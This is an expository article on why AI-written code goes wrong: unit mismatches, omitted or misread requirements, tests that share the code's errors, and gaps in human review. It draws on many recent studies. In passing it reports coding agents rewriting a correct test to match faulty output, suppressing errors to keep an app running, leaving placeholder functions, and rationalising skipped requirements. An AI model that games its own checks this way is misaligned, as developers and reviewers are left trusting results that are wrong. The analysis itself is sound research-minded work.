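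The questions came from four templates, and two of them produced nearly all of these errors.

| Template | Questions | Correct | Off by an exact power of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two volumes | 200 | 98.0% | 0 |
| Difference between two distances | 200 | 93.5% | 12 |
| Total length of several equal pieces | 300 | 44.3% | 158 |
| Fraction of a container's capacity | 300 | 61.0% | 95 |

The result therefore covers one model and mostly two kinds of problem. Atta-Duncan also ran a compressed version of Mistral Small 4 with its reasoning mode switched off. Its median reply to these questions was 11 tokens, while the Qwen models, also with reasoning off, typically wrote 168 or more. Mistral may have skipped the conversion because it wrote so little, though the replies alone are not enough to establish this. That explanation would fit the finding by Bui and colleagues that step-by-step reasoning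 helps with unfamiliar units.

A different risk in longer calculations is that a number may change units halfway through. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the beginning of a solution to a school maths problem and asked them to finish it. In one version, tested on 100 problems, the solution switched units partway, for instance from 240 minutes to 14,400 seconds. The arithmetic stayed correct, so the models only had to keep track of the unit.

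Average accuracy fell from 94.8% to 86.2%. The small model Ministral 3B lost 33 percentage points and GPT-4o-mini lost 20, the only two statistically significant drops. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 2 points. Aravindan and Kejriwal found that planted arithmetic mistakes often prompted a model to check the working, while unit errors "frequently cascade silently". In one case, GPT-4o-mini kept working in seconds on a problem that asked for minutes, and answered 9,600 seconds.

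The average drop probably overstates the problem. Many of the questions ask how long something takes but don't name a unit, so a correct answer in seconds could count as wrong. Aravindan and Kejriwal advise caution for this reason.

Neither experiment involved code. A model that writes a program has to write the right conversion factor only once, and the computer then does the arithmetic for every input. That removes the risk of a slip in a single calculation, but if the factor is missing, every result is wrong. Code also tends to omit the unit, which the carpenter problem states beside the number. The silent errors in long calculations may be the closer parallel, since a program also passes intermediate results from one step to the next.

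### Errors in the reference answer

Some apparent errors by models are errors in the benchmark. In *SCICODE-VERIFIED*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) checked SciCode, a widely used benchmark of research-level scientific programming. They dropped one of its 65 test problems because it had no unique answer, and found 262 defects in the other 64. Of these, 192 could cause a correct program to fail.

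Of the 262 defects, the largest group, 77, were conventions that the reference answer relied on but the problem left out, such as a sign or whether counting starts at 0 or 1. At least eight defects involved units or the base of a logarithm, which sets the unit of information. One problem gave the unit of a result as inverse square ångströms instead of square ångströms. Another gave the properties of argon in kilograms and metres, but its tests used dimensionless units. A third did not specify whether an entropy should be in bits or nats, which differ by a factor of 0.693.

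Twelve models solved 45% to 60% of the individual steps on the original benchmark and 84% to 98% on the corrected version. For the four models with a full before-and-after comparison, the number of failed steps fell by 69% to 93%. Hu and colleagues did all the reviewing themselves and mostly ran each model once, but these gains are too large to be explained by chance.

The 192 defects are a share of the benchmark's faults, not of the models' mistakes, so they can't be used to estimate what share of the unit errors reported elsewhere are false alarms. Each study has to be checked separately. The errors in Atta-Duncan's study are well supported, because each question names the unit of the answer and the correct value is exact. The program that marked the answers wrongly rejected numbers written in the form 1.494 × 10⁴. Fixing this raised Mistral's score on problems with scientific notation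 from 0.5% to 99.6%, but left its score on unit conversion at 69.9%. The error in carbon's molar mass in the graphene project is equally clear. The PRBench scores are harder to judge, because an agent may have lost marks for a reasonable choice about something the paper didn't specify.

Hu and colleagues also regraded the four models' original programs against the corrected tests, which produced only 20% to 35% of the improvement. The rest came when the models wrote new programs from the corrected problem statements. Part of that could be luck in the new attempts, but much of it probably came from stating the missing conventions.

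Many of the original programs used a different convention from the one the reference answer needed. It is unfair to blame the model for that in a test of ability, but in a working system the mismatch does the same damage whoever is to blame. Experts wrote the SciCode problems for other people to solve and still left dozens of conventions unstated, and an ordinary ticket in a software project is unlikely to be written more carefully.

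### How often it happens

None of these studies counts how many generated programs contain a unit mismatch, but results on the corrected SciCode give a rough upper limit for one setting. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the twelve models, failed 5 of 287 steps for any reason, so unit mismatches that the tests could detect affected fewer than 2% of its steps. The weakest model failed about 16%. The corrected problems state the conventions that their tests rely on and include background written by experts, so the limit doesn't apply to a project where knots are mentioned only in the speed log's manual.

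## How requirements are left out

A stopping-distance function can use the right units throughout and still violate the ferry's other rule, that it must reject any reading older than 2 seconds. This can happen in three ways. The developer may never have stated the rule, leaving the model to fill the gap. The model may have misread the rule. Or the model may have interpreted it correctly but not implemented it. The code below shows an example of each.

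```python
# Never stated: the request doesn't mention the age of a reading
def stopping_distance(speed_knots):
    v = speed_knots * 0.5144
    return v**2 / (2 * 0.1)

# Stated and misread: "reject" has become "warn"
def stopping_distance(speed_knots, age_seconds):
    if age_seconds > 2:
        print("warning: old speed reading")
    v = speed_knots * 0.5144
    return v**2 / (2 * 0.1)

# Stated and understood, but not implemented
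def check_age(age_seconds):
    pass    # TODO: reject readings older than 2 seconds

def stopping_distance(speed_knots, age_seconds):
    check_age(age_seconds)
    v = speed_knots * 0.5144
    return v**2 / (2 * 0.1)
```

For a reading of 10 knots that is 30 seconds old, every version returns 132.3 metres, but the remedy depends on why the rule was left out. If nobody stated the rule, writing it down may be enough. If the model misread it, the rule needs plainer wording, such as "raise an error and return no distance". If the model understood the rule and still left it out, better wording won't help much, and someone has to check the code against the specification, for example by matching each requirement to a test.

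### Requirements nobody stated

*AM-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents handle incomplete tasks, distinguishes missing information from ambiguous information. The rule is missing if the ferry ticket doesn't mention the age of readings, and ambiguous if the ticket says to "ignore stale readings", because 2 seconds, 10 seconds and a minute are all reasonable limits. A model that can't ask questions has to choose one, as *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) notes.

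Requirements are commonly left unstated. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) reports on 180 pieces of generated code. Every task involved at least two unstated assumptions, about matters such as input validation, data formats and what to do after an error, and the average was 3.8.

*DevIntent* (2026) measured how often models' unstated assumptions are wrong, using 49 programming problems with constraints that the prompt didn't mention. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed the stated test 5.7% of the time, but it failed the hidden constraints between 15.4% and 42.9% of the time, depending on the constraint. GPT-4.1 did slightly worse on both. Each model wrote five solutions per problem. In 45 of the 47 problems scored for Sonnet, either every solution violated the hidden constraints or none did, so running the model again would rarely have exposed the missing requirement.

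In *Are They All Good?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of such errors in the reasoning that models write before their code. They studied OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, all reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025. In the reasoning for 813 programs that failed their tests, they attributed 53.6% of the faults to the prompt and 40.1% to the model.

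In one task, the function had to remove the path separator (the slash in "docs/") from the end of each string. The prompt didn't specify what to do with two separators in a row. The model removed both, but the tests required it to remove only one. The model's reasoning was logical, and a human programmer could easily have made the same choice.

### What happens when people write the requirements down

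*How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) describes an experiment to measure how much a fuller specification helps. Each of the 72 participants had taken a course in requirements engineering and received one of two Python tasks, either to suggest free meeting slots in a calendar or to decide whether limited resources could satisfy a list of requests. Both task descriptions left important rules open. For example, the calendar task called for slots within "typical working hours" but didn't specify the hours.

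All participants wrote their code with the free version of ChatGPT-4o. One group of 24 started straight away. Another 24 first filled in a light template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The remaining 24 first filled in a full template, which also covered invariants (properties that must always hold), prohibited behaviours, edge cases and rules for breaking ties. Onagh and Nayebi then ran 33 hidden tests on each program.

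| | No template | Light template | Full template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of tests failed, out of 33 | 21.5 | 19.7 | 11.4 |
| Failures on tests of invariants | 93% | 85% | 31% |
| Failures on tests of unsupported assumptions | 58% | 50% | 24% |
| Failures on tests of edge cases | 48% | 48% | 31% |
| Failures on tests of omitted constraints | 76% | 71% | 51% |

The light template cut failures by 8.7% and the full template by 47.2%. Invariant violations fell by 66.1% and unsupported assumptions by 59.5%, but omitted constraints, the category closest to the ferry's missing age check, fell by only about a third. Even with the full template, only one of the 24 programs passed all 33 tests.

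One possible reason is that participants left many of their written requirements out of their prompts. Those with the full template mentioned about 60% of their specified items, and those with the light template about 45%. If a developer writes the 2-second rule in a document but leaves it out of the prompt, the effect is the same as if nobody had stated it.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. A simple comparison of the three groups found a highly significant difference (p < 0.001). In a second analysis that adjusted for the task, the full template's advantage was less significant (p = 0.029), and it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons (p = 0.205). Filling in the full template also made people think about the problem for longer, so the wording of the specification may explain only part of the improvement. Onagh and Nayebi based some hidden tests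 on rules they considered plausible, so a program could fail for implementing a different but reasonable rule.

The participants then had to add a new requirement, such as a rule that no Friday meeting may start after 15:00. This broke at least one previously passing test in four of the 24 full-template programs and in two programs in each of the other groups. The affected programs failed about one of these tests each in the full-template and no-template groups, and four or five each in the light-template group. With only eight affected programs, these differences could easily be due to chance.

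The templates also changed how people judged their own code. Participants without a template overestimated the share of hidden tests they would pass by about 23 percentage points, while those with the full template underestimated it by 22 points. The second group was no more accurate, but a developer who is too doubtful will probably check more. All participants had confirmed before submitting that their code passed at least five tests of their own, so those tests had left out the same rules as the code.

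ChatGPT-4o is now an old model. The results for Sonnet 4.6 in *DevIntent* suggest that newer models still guess wrongly about unstated requirements, but it is unclear how much a full template would reduce those errors.

### Requirements stated and misread

Researchers at DAPLab, a computer science lab at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications with five AI coding tools and recorded what went wrong. Their November 2025 tests included tools running Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one example, a shop was supposed to take 10% off any order over $40, but the agent took 10% off each item that cost more than $40.

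| Cart | Correct total | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| One item at $50 | $45 | $45 |
| Items at $50 and $30 | $72 | $75 |
| Three items at $20 | $54 | $60 |

A developer who tried the code with a single $50 item would see the correct price. Like the function that warns about old readings, this code contains something that looks like the required rule, so the error is harder to spot than if the rule were missing entirely.

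Zhang and colleagues describe a similar misreading. A function had to turn file paths into search patterns but leave existing patterns unchanged. The prompt gave "pp:root/somedir" as an example of an existing pattern. The model's plan was to recognise patterns by special characters such as an asterisk or a question mark. The example contains no such characters, so the code would have changed it.

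A model can also miss a stated requirement. Another prompt asked for code to write a file and included the instruction "Create any containing directories as needed." The model's plan covered checking whether the file already existed, writing it and setting its permissions, but not creating directories. Code that follows this plan fails when the chosen folder doesn't exist. Zhang and colleagues classify this as a missed implicit requirement, although the prompt stated it plainly. The same task did have an implicit requirement, which was to report when the file hadn't been written. The program was supposed to stop if the file already existed and overwriting was off, but the prompt didn't specify whether to report this. The model's plan was simply to exit, while Zhang and colleagues argue that the program should raise an error so that the user knows.

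Of the faults they attributed to the model's own reasoning, 59.7% involved implicit requirements and 35.8% explicit ones, so only about 14% of all the faults they traced involved a requirement they considered clearly stated. The true share may be higher, because the missing directories would also belong in that group.

Agents seem especially likely to drop constraints before they write any code. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared agents' planning with lists of what a good plan should contain. Averaged over six models, Claude Code covered 79.7% of the expected points about where to edit, 64.5% of those about how to make the change, and 41.6% of those about constraints and validation. For Codex the figures were 65.6%, 49.0% and 37.1%. An agent may still implement a constraint that it didn't plan for, so these figures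 don't directly measure omissions from the code. But they are consistent with *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), which tested an agent on business software and lists "rules dropped before reasoning even begins" among the agent's main failures.

### Requirements understood but not implemented

Correct reasoning doesn't guarantee correct code. In the counts from Zhang and colleagues, 56 of 241 correct reasoning chains (23%) led to code that failed its tests, although they report 18.5% in their text. The failure rate was 7% (12 of 182) when the task was to write a single function and 75% (44 of 59) when it was the harder task of adding a feature to an existing project. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to models not following their own steps, though some could be ordinary bugs.

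A model may depart from its plan because the requirement conflicts with a default, as in the cases Tang reports. It may also rationalize not meeting the requirement. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that consider a choice that meets a requirement, then commit to one that doesn't, for a reason they find acceptable. The second choice would meet the requirement if the agent's premises were true, but the task description may not support them.

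An agent might plan to raise an error when a reading is 2 seconds old, then notice that the speed log sends ten readings a second. It could conclude that no reading will ever get that old and leave the check out. But a reading can get that old if the log freezes, which is the situation the check is meant to catch.

*TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, suggests two reasons why an agent might recognise an implicit requirement and skip it. Training that rewards a model for passing tests gives no credit for behaviour that the tests don't check, and the software that runs a coding agent often instructs it to make minimal changes. No experiment in the paper directly supports either explanation, but both would apply to the age check, which adds lines to the function and doesn't change the result of a test that uses a fresh reading. So if most models omit a requirement, they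 may have been unable to infer it, or they may have inferred it but had no reason to implement it.

Placeholders are clear evidence that a model picked up a requirement but did not implement it. In *RealBench*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked six models to write 61 complete Python projects. The prompts included diagrams that named the required classes and functions and described what each should do. In one project, the model created a class for robot navigation with the right function names, including one to move the robot, but the functions contained only the word "pass", which does nothing in Python. Calling the movement function raises no error, but the robot does not move.

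Other omissions in the same benchmark were less obvious. One project was supposed to audit the text stored in a database, but the generated version could create and delete collections of text and had no auditing function. In a web application, student registration accepted data in two formats, while teacher registration accepted only one.

GPT-4o, writing one file at a time, produced on average 91% of the required classes and functions, but its code passed 16% of the tests. No model passed more than 20% of the tests on average. These scores reflect other faults as well as omissions, because one faulty import can make many tests fail. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and could not run their code. A current agent that runs its own tests would be more likely to find an empty function, if one of the tests calls it.

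An agent can also undo a check it has written. Columbia DAPLab found that agents often suppress errors to keep an application running. In a journal application, a request for a summary failed because the agent had used a placeholder instead of a real access key, and the user saw a stock sentence beginning "Today was a good day". In the ferry's software, the stopping-distance function might correctly raise an error for an old reading, but the calling code might catch the error and keep showing the last distance.

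### Missing checks that cause crashes

In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) analysed 86,726 programs that had failed to compile or crashed. Seven models had written the programs for contest-style problems in C, C++, Java and Rust. The researchers conclude that generated code often lacks basic input validation and memory-safety checks, but they inferred this from the types of error and did not count the missing checks. GPT-4.1-mini, one of the seven models, also classified the errors.

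Attempts to use a position outside a list or other block of memory caused 51% of crashes in C, 60% in C++ and 46% in Java, more than any other cause in each language. In one Java program, a loop looked up the item two places before the current one without checking that it existed. At position 1, the program tried to read item −1 and crashed.

The sample holds only code that failed to compile or run, so it excludes code that runs but gives wrong results, such as the faulty ferry functions. However, the same omission can crash a program in one language and go unnoticed in another. Numbers too large for their variables caused 44% of the crashes in Rust but only about 5% in each of the other three languages. The models probably left out the same check in all four, but Rust itself checks for such overflows during testing and stops the program, while C, C++ and Java usually continue with a wrong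 number.

The share of crashes caused by badly handled input also varied by language, from 26% in Java and 22% in Rust to 4% in C++ and 1% in C. Programs in C and C++ often read input with functions that skip unexpected spaces and blank lines, so a mistake about the format can produce a wrong answer instead of a crash. A low crash rate is therefore weak evidence that a program contains the checks it needs.

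### When removing detail helps

Specifying every requirement does not always help. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) found tasks in which removing a detail from the prompt led to correct code. They tested ten models on two benchmarks, deleting one constraint from each problem that contained any. The share of problems solved fell by an average of 11.8 percentage points on HumanEval, whose problems are only a few lines long, but by only 0.9 on LiveCodeBench, whose contest problems have long descriptions, explicit limits and worked examples.

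The change on LiveCodeBench was small because gains offset most of the losses. On average, a model failed 39 problems that it had solved before the deletion and solved 29 that it had failed. On 14 problems, the deletion helped at least two models and harmed none.

In one of the improved problems, the task is to find the shortest trip that visits every city on a road network without loops. In the example, the roads total 9 in length, so travelling each one in both directions gives 18. The traveller doesn't have to return to the start, so they can cover the longest route between two cities, which is 7, only once. The answer is 18 − 7 = 11. The model instead subtracted the longest single road, which is 4, and got 14. After the researchers deleted a line stating that no road was longer than a billion, the model used the correct method.

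Akli and colleagues think that the deleted line had prompted the model to recall a memorised solution that didn't fit the problem. A familiar context can trigger the wrong default convention in a similar way. They examined 54 problems that Claude Sonnet 4 solved only after a deletion, and concluded that the deleted line had led the model to misread the input format in 21, to use the wrong method in 19, and to write a buggy optimisation in nine.

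The paper describes the study as exploratory, and its explanations are judgements made after seeing the results. Each model gave only one answer to each version of a problem. Almost any change to a prompt can turn some wrong answers into right ones, so part of the improvement may be luck.

Models may also be less likely to meet each requirement when the list is long. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models with up to 12 constraints at a time. The average chance of meeting a constraint was 72% when it was the only one, and each further constraint multiplied that chance by about 0.922, which gives about 29% with 12 constraints. The decline was much smaller for the best models. It may also depend on the type of constraint, since the models in Tang's experiment almost never broke ordinary coding constraints, even with six at a time.

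The ferry's specification should still include the 2-second rule. Eight of the ten models that Akli and colleagues tested did slightly worse on LiveCodeBench after the deletions. The deletions that helped several models mostly removed a limit on the size or range of the input, which describes the data a program will receive, not how it must behave. The rest of a LiveCodeBench problem also often contains enough information to make up for a missing line, but nothing else in the ferry's specification gives the 2-second limit. It is better to state every behaviour whose absence would matter, preferably with an example, and to include fewer details that don't affect what the code must do.

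## Why tests written by the same model pass

Suppose a model writes the ferry's stopping-distance function, treats the speed log's knots as metres per second, and then writes a test for it.

```python
def stopping_distance(speed_knots, age_seconds):
    if age_seconds > 2:
        raise ValueError("speed reading too old")
    return speed_knots**2 / (2 * 0.1)

def test_stopping_distance():
    # 10**2 / (2 * 0.1) = 500 metres
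    assert stopping_distance(10, 0) == 500
```

The test passes, although the right answer is 132.3 metres. It would catch an arithmetic mistake, such as leaving out the 2 and returning 1,000, but it can't catch the wrong unit, because the expected answer contains the same mistake as the code. The Mars Climate Orbiter's software passed its acceptance test because of the same kind of shared error. Code and test can also share an omission, such as the missing age check.

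### What a shared error costs

Let *p* be the probability that a function contains an error, *s* the chance that its test shares the misreading behind the error, and *c* the chance that the test catches an error it doesn't share. A shared error always passes. Any other error passes with probability 1 − *c*. The proportion of functions that are wrong and still pass is therefore

escape rate = p × [s + (1 − s)(1 − c)]

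Suppose there are 2,000 functions, with *p* = 5%, *s* = 30% and *c* = 90%. These values are illustrative, not measured. A hundred of the functions are wrong.

| | Wrong functions | Caught | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error shared by the test | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Error not shared | 70 | 63 | 7 |
| Total | 100 | 63 | 37 |

The escape rate is 1.85%, or 37 faulty functions in 2,000. If the tests were independent of the code, they would catch 90 of the 100 errors, leaving 10 faulty functions and an escape rate of 0.5%.

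More tests of the same kind raise *c* but don't change *s*. Even if *c* were 100%, the 30 shared errors would still pass, for a rate of 1.5%. Halving *s* to 15% would do more, lowering the rate to about 1.2%. Shared misreadings make up 30% of the errors before testing and 81% of those that remain afterward.

A single value of *s* doesn't show how much it varies between kinds of error. It is probably close to zero for a mistyped variable name and much higher for an error caused by a default convention, because the model is likely to use the same convention in the test.

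Raising *c* is not easy either. A test at 0 knots has an obvious right answer, 0 metres, but every version of the ferry function would pass it. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) found this trade-off in small models. The inputs most likely to expose an error were generally those whose correct output was hardest for the model to predict.

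### Tests written from existing code

A test can also repeat an error even when the model hasn't misread the specification. A developer may ask an agent to "add tests for stopping_distance" and give it only the function. The agent works out that the function returns 500 for an input of 10 and uses 500 as the expected answer. The test is useful for detecting later edits that change the result, but it doesn't check whether 500 is correct. Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Meets Verification*, call this a "circularity of error". Older test generators that don't use language models have the same weakness, and *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024), a study of 24 Java projects, found that language models mostly share it.

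Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often such tests lock in a fault. They planted small faults, such as an inverted condition, in the changed code of 145 pull requests from three large Python projects. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then wrote a test for each faulty version without seeing the correct one.

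| Project | Tests that pass only on the faulty code | Tests that pass only on the correct code |
|---|---|---|
| SciPy | 16.9% | 2.6% |
| Qiskit | 8.4% | 2.4% |
| pandas | 16.9% | 4.8% |

The remaining tests passed on both versions or failed on both. In one SciPy example, the planted fault inverted a check for a missing setting, so the most ordinary call to the function crashed. The generated test asserted that this call raises an error.

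The right-hand column overstates how well generated tests reveal faults in normal use, because test generators usually discard or rewrite any test that fails on the current code. This practice would have removed every test that revealed a fault. Charoosaei and colleagues kept those tests only to count them.

Between 83% and 91% of the tests that locked in a fault still did so at the end of the project history that the researchers followed. A developer who later adds the missing factor of 0.5144 to the ferry function would see a test fail with "expected 500, got 132.3" and would have to work out which number is wrong. The percentages may not hold for real projects, because the faults were mechanical edits, not mistakes made by a programmer or a model.

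*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measures how often tests written by models detect mistakes that models had made. Five models, mostly small ones, wrote programs for three sets of Python problems, and the researchers kept wrong programs whose faults were fairly hard to expose. The models then wrote tests under several conditions. The tests detected about 25% of the faults when the model wrote them in a fresh session with only the task description, and about 14% when it wrote them in the same conversation as the faulty code.

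Another comparison used fresh sessions throughout and varied what the model received. Adding the faulty code to the description cut detection by 13.2 percentage points on average. Tests written from the code and description together did only 1.9 points better than tests written from the code alone, a difference that wasn't statistically significant for any model. So even when a specification clearly calls for knots, a model that is also given a function that squares the raw reading may write a test that misses the error.

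Asking the models to reason step by step, or to question their own tests, did not close the gap. The amount of testing did not explain it either, because the tests ran more than 95% of the lines in both the fresh session and the shared conversation. Tests written from the description alone often reached the faulty behaviour less frequently than the others but caught more faults. Konstantinou and colleagues therefore suspect that the difference comes from the tests' expected answers, although they did not check those answers directly.

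Even the better method missed three quarters of the faults. Some of those misses may be due to shared misreadings, and others to inputs that nobody tested. The experiment doesn't separate the two causes, so it doesn't provide a value for *s*.

### Writing code and testing it are different skills

These experiments stop once the model has written its tests. A coding agent then runs the tests and revises the code, which can help if the tests are right, but if they are wrong the agent may break a correct program while trying to fix it. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* that repair based on test results struggled on basic problems for this reason, though it showed promise on harder ones.

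*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) studied the whole process with current models. Its 17 tasks involve the finite element method, which divides an object such as a ship's hull into small pieces and calculates how each one deforms under load. Fifteen models worked from detailed specifications, without running any code. Each model made five attempts at every task, both writing the program and writing tests for it. A program's output had to match a reference program's on all the chosen inputs. A test had to accept the reference program and reject the deliberately faulty versions assigned to it.

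| Model | Correct programs | Successful tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 74.3% |

Anthropic's Fable was the best at writing programs but only middling at writing tests, while OpenAI's Luna was weak at writing programs but third-best at writing tests. The benchmark scores programs and tests by different rules, so the rankings are more informative than the gaps between the percentages. On two versions of a task about bending plates, Fable wrote a correct program in all five attempts but no successful tests. *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split on an earlier, easier version of the benchmark, where Gemini 3 Pro was the best at writing programs and GPT-5 was the best at writing tests.

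Hamdi and colleagues also measured consistency with two scores. Pass@3 is the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, and Pass³ is the chance that all three do. If a model solves a task in three of its five attempts, any group of three attempts includes a success, so its Pass@3 is 100%. Only one of the ten groups contains only successes, so its Pass³ is 10%.

Six models also worked as agents that could run and revise their code. With the simple agent program SimpleAgent, Claude Opus 5 produced at least one correct program in three attempts on 96.5% of tasks (Pass@3), but all three were correct on only 77.1% (Pass³). No combination of model and agent program in this part of the study had a Pass³ above 78.8%. Three attempts are therefore very likely to include a correct program, but a developer still has to identify it. If the developer has only each attempt's own tests to go by,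 a wrong program may look as good as a correct one.

### How the agents' own checks failed

The agents submitted 926 programs, of which 249 (27%) were wrong. Hamdi and colleagues examined the record of each failure to find out why the agent's own checks had missed it. The agent had done some testing before every failure. Three language models classified each record, and a fourth decided the 145 on which they didn't fully agree. A record could fall into several categories.

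| What went wrong | Share of the 249 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate coverage | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a vibration program only on a perfect cube, and it failed on distorted shapes |
| Reliance on generic consistency checks | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took properties such as a symmetric matrix as proof that the whole method was right |
| Error shared by test and code | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter in the same way in both |
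| Test changed to fit the code | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output |
| Code changed after testing | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna edited a formula after its tests had passed and submitted it unchecked |
| Assertions too weak | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected answer, so a result of zero would pass |

Generic consistency checks are especially poor at finding unit errors. An agent could check that the ferry's stopping distance is zero at zero speed, that it rises with speed, and that doubling the speed quadruples it. The correct function passes all three checks, but so do the incorrect versions that return 500 and 99.9 metres.

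When a model changes a test to fit its code, the test can end up repeating the code's error instead of catching it. Kimi K3's original test had the correct expected stress and exposed the fault in its program. The agent treated the program as correct and changed the test to match, so the test passed with the fault still in place.

The 28.5% is a share of the 249 wrong programs that the agents submitted, which exclude any errors the agents found and fixed along the way. It can't be used as *s* in the formula, because *s* is a share of all the errors that a model makes, including those that its tests catch. In the illustration above, *s* was 30% but shared errors made up 81% of the escapes. If shared errors were 28.5% of the escapes, *s* would be about 4% with a *c* of 90%, and about 17% with a *c* of 50%. Even this calculation simplifies, because the categories overlap and a program with a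 shared error may also have had poor coverage.

### A separate coder and tester

After seeing these failures, Hamdi and colleagues tried using different models for the two jobs, with GPT-6 Astra writing the code and Claude Fable 5.1 testing it. The tester had the specification and could run a compiled copy of the program, but it couldn't read the source code or the coder's conversation. It kept its tests from one version to the next and sent written feedback, and only it could approve the final program.

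| | At least one success in three | All three succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Astra alone, one response | 93.5% | 68.8% |
| Fable alone, one response | 93.5% | 79.4% |
| Fable codes, Astra tests | 91.8% | 84.7% |
| Astra codes, Fable tests | 97.6% | 88.8% |

For example, in one run Fable, as the coder, wrote a program to simulate stretching a rubber-like material and checked it against a case with a known exact solution. The largest error was about 10⁻¹¹. Astra tested other shapes and loads, and the program failed seven of 15 tests. Fable corrected one calculation, which left four failures. Astra then shifted the object's whole boundary sideways. This should have moved every interior point by the same amount, but it didn't. Fable traced the problem to a wrong derivative, and the next version passed all 27 tests Astra had by then, as well as the benchmark's own evaluation.

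The pair's 88.8% is the highest Pass³ in the study, 9.4 points above Fable alone. But the models in the first two rows could not run their code, while the pair could run it, revise it and use far more computing. Those advantages matter even without a separate tester, since Claude Opus 5's Pass³ rose from 65.9% to 77.1% when it worked as a single agent. The fair baseline would be Astra or Fable as a single agent with the same budget, which Hamdi and colleagues did not test.

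The paper describes the result as exploratory and calls for an equal-budget comparison. The experiment covered one pair of models and was designed in response to failures on the same 17 tasks. It also changed several things at once, including the tester's identity, what the tester could see and its power to block a submission, so any of these could account for the gain.

Fable, the tester, approved 85 programs, but six of them were wrong, including four on a single task about the shape functions of a triangular element. Fable's tests for that task had scored 100% in the earlier trial, rejecting every deliberately faulty version. Astra's mistakes were evidently different from the faults the benchmark's designers had planted.

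### When a second instance of one model helps

The pairing of Astra and Fable provides little evidence about what happens when a developer opens a second session with the same model. The formula implies that tests remove a fraction (1 − *s*)*c* of the errors, which is 63% with the illustrative values but only 9% if *s* is 90%. A second session therefore helps somewhat whenever *s* is below 1, and it helps more the further the separation lowers *s*.

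Keeping the code out of the session that writes the tests has the best evidence. In an experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, detection rose from about 14% to 25% when the same model wrote tests in a fresh session with only the task description, instead of seeing the code. On one set of problems, the tests written without the code still detected more even when the researchers made the descriptions vaguer.

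A fresh session doesn't remove a misreading that comes from training or from a gap in the specification. In *DevIntent*, when one model wrote five solutions, nearly always either all five broke a hidden constraint or none did. A tester working from the same incomplete ticket will probably make the same guess. Rewording the prompt seems to help little. Nogueira and colleagues found that voting among three programs achieved 44% of the improvement possible with independent failures when the prompting styles differed, and 41% when they were the same. Failures also coincided more on edge cases, where a good test is most valuable. The experiment compared programs only with each other, but a model writing a test has to work out the expected answer from the same specification, so the pattern may well apply to tests too.

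A different model is usually a better choice to write the tests, although it isn't fully independent either. Ron and colleagues compared programs from different coding agents on a million inputs. In 87 of the 158 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs. In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) found that a model's plausible but wrong programs were just as confusing to other models as to the model that wrote them, which also matters when a model reviews code.

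It is unclear whether better models will reduce this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed with each other more often when both were wrong, but it did not study coding. In the programs Nogueira and colleagues examined, the stronger models had more distinctive failures.

Taking the most common answer from many instances of a model can make a default convention look even more certain. Taherkhani and colleagues generate tests from the description, choose each expected answer by majority vote, and run the tests on several candidate programs. They score each group of programs that pass the same tests by multiplying the number of tests passed by the square root of the number of programs. This raised the proportion of valid tests by up to 39%, so it is good at filtering out random mistakes. But suppose that seven of ten programs and seven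 of ten tests treat the ferry's speed in knots as metres per second. The wrong group scores 7 × √7 = 18.5 and the right group scores 3 × √3 = 5.2, so the method would discard the three correct tests.

In the ferry example, a second instance of the model is useful for writing the tests if its session includes the sentence "the speed log reports knots" but not the function.

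## Why human reviewers miss these errors

Suppose the ferry function passes its tests and the coding agent opens a pull request. A human reviewer sees the change as a diff, which marks added lines with a plus sign and shows a few unchanged lines around them.

```diff
 def update_display(log):
     show_speed(log.speed)
+    show_distance(stopping_distance(log.speed))

+def stopping_distance(speed):
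+    # d = v^2 / (2a), where a is 0.1 m/s^2
+    return speed**2 / (2 * 0.1)    # metres
```

The formula and the comment are correct, but the function treats knots as metres per second and accepts readings of any age.

### What the diff leaves out

To find the wrong unit, the reviewer has to trace "log.speed" back to its source, which may mean opening the speed log's manual. Nothing in the diff prompts them to do this, because "speed" is a reasonable name for a speed in any unit.

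To find the missing age check, the reviewer has to open the specification, read the 2-second rule and look for code that enforces it. The diff would show the deleted lines if the agent had removed an existing check, but nobody ever wrote this one, so the diff doesn't show that it is missing.

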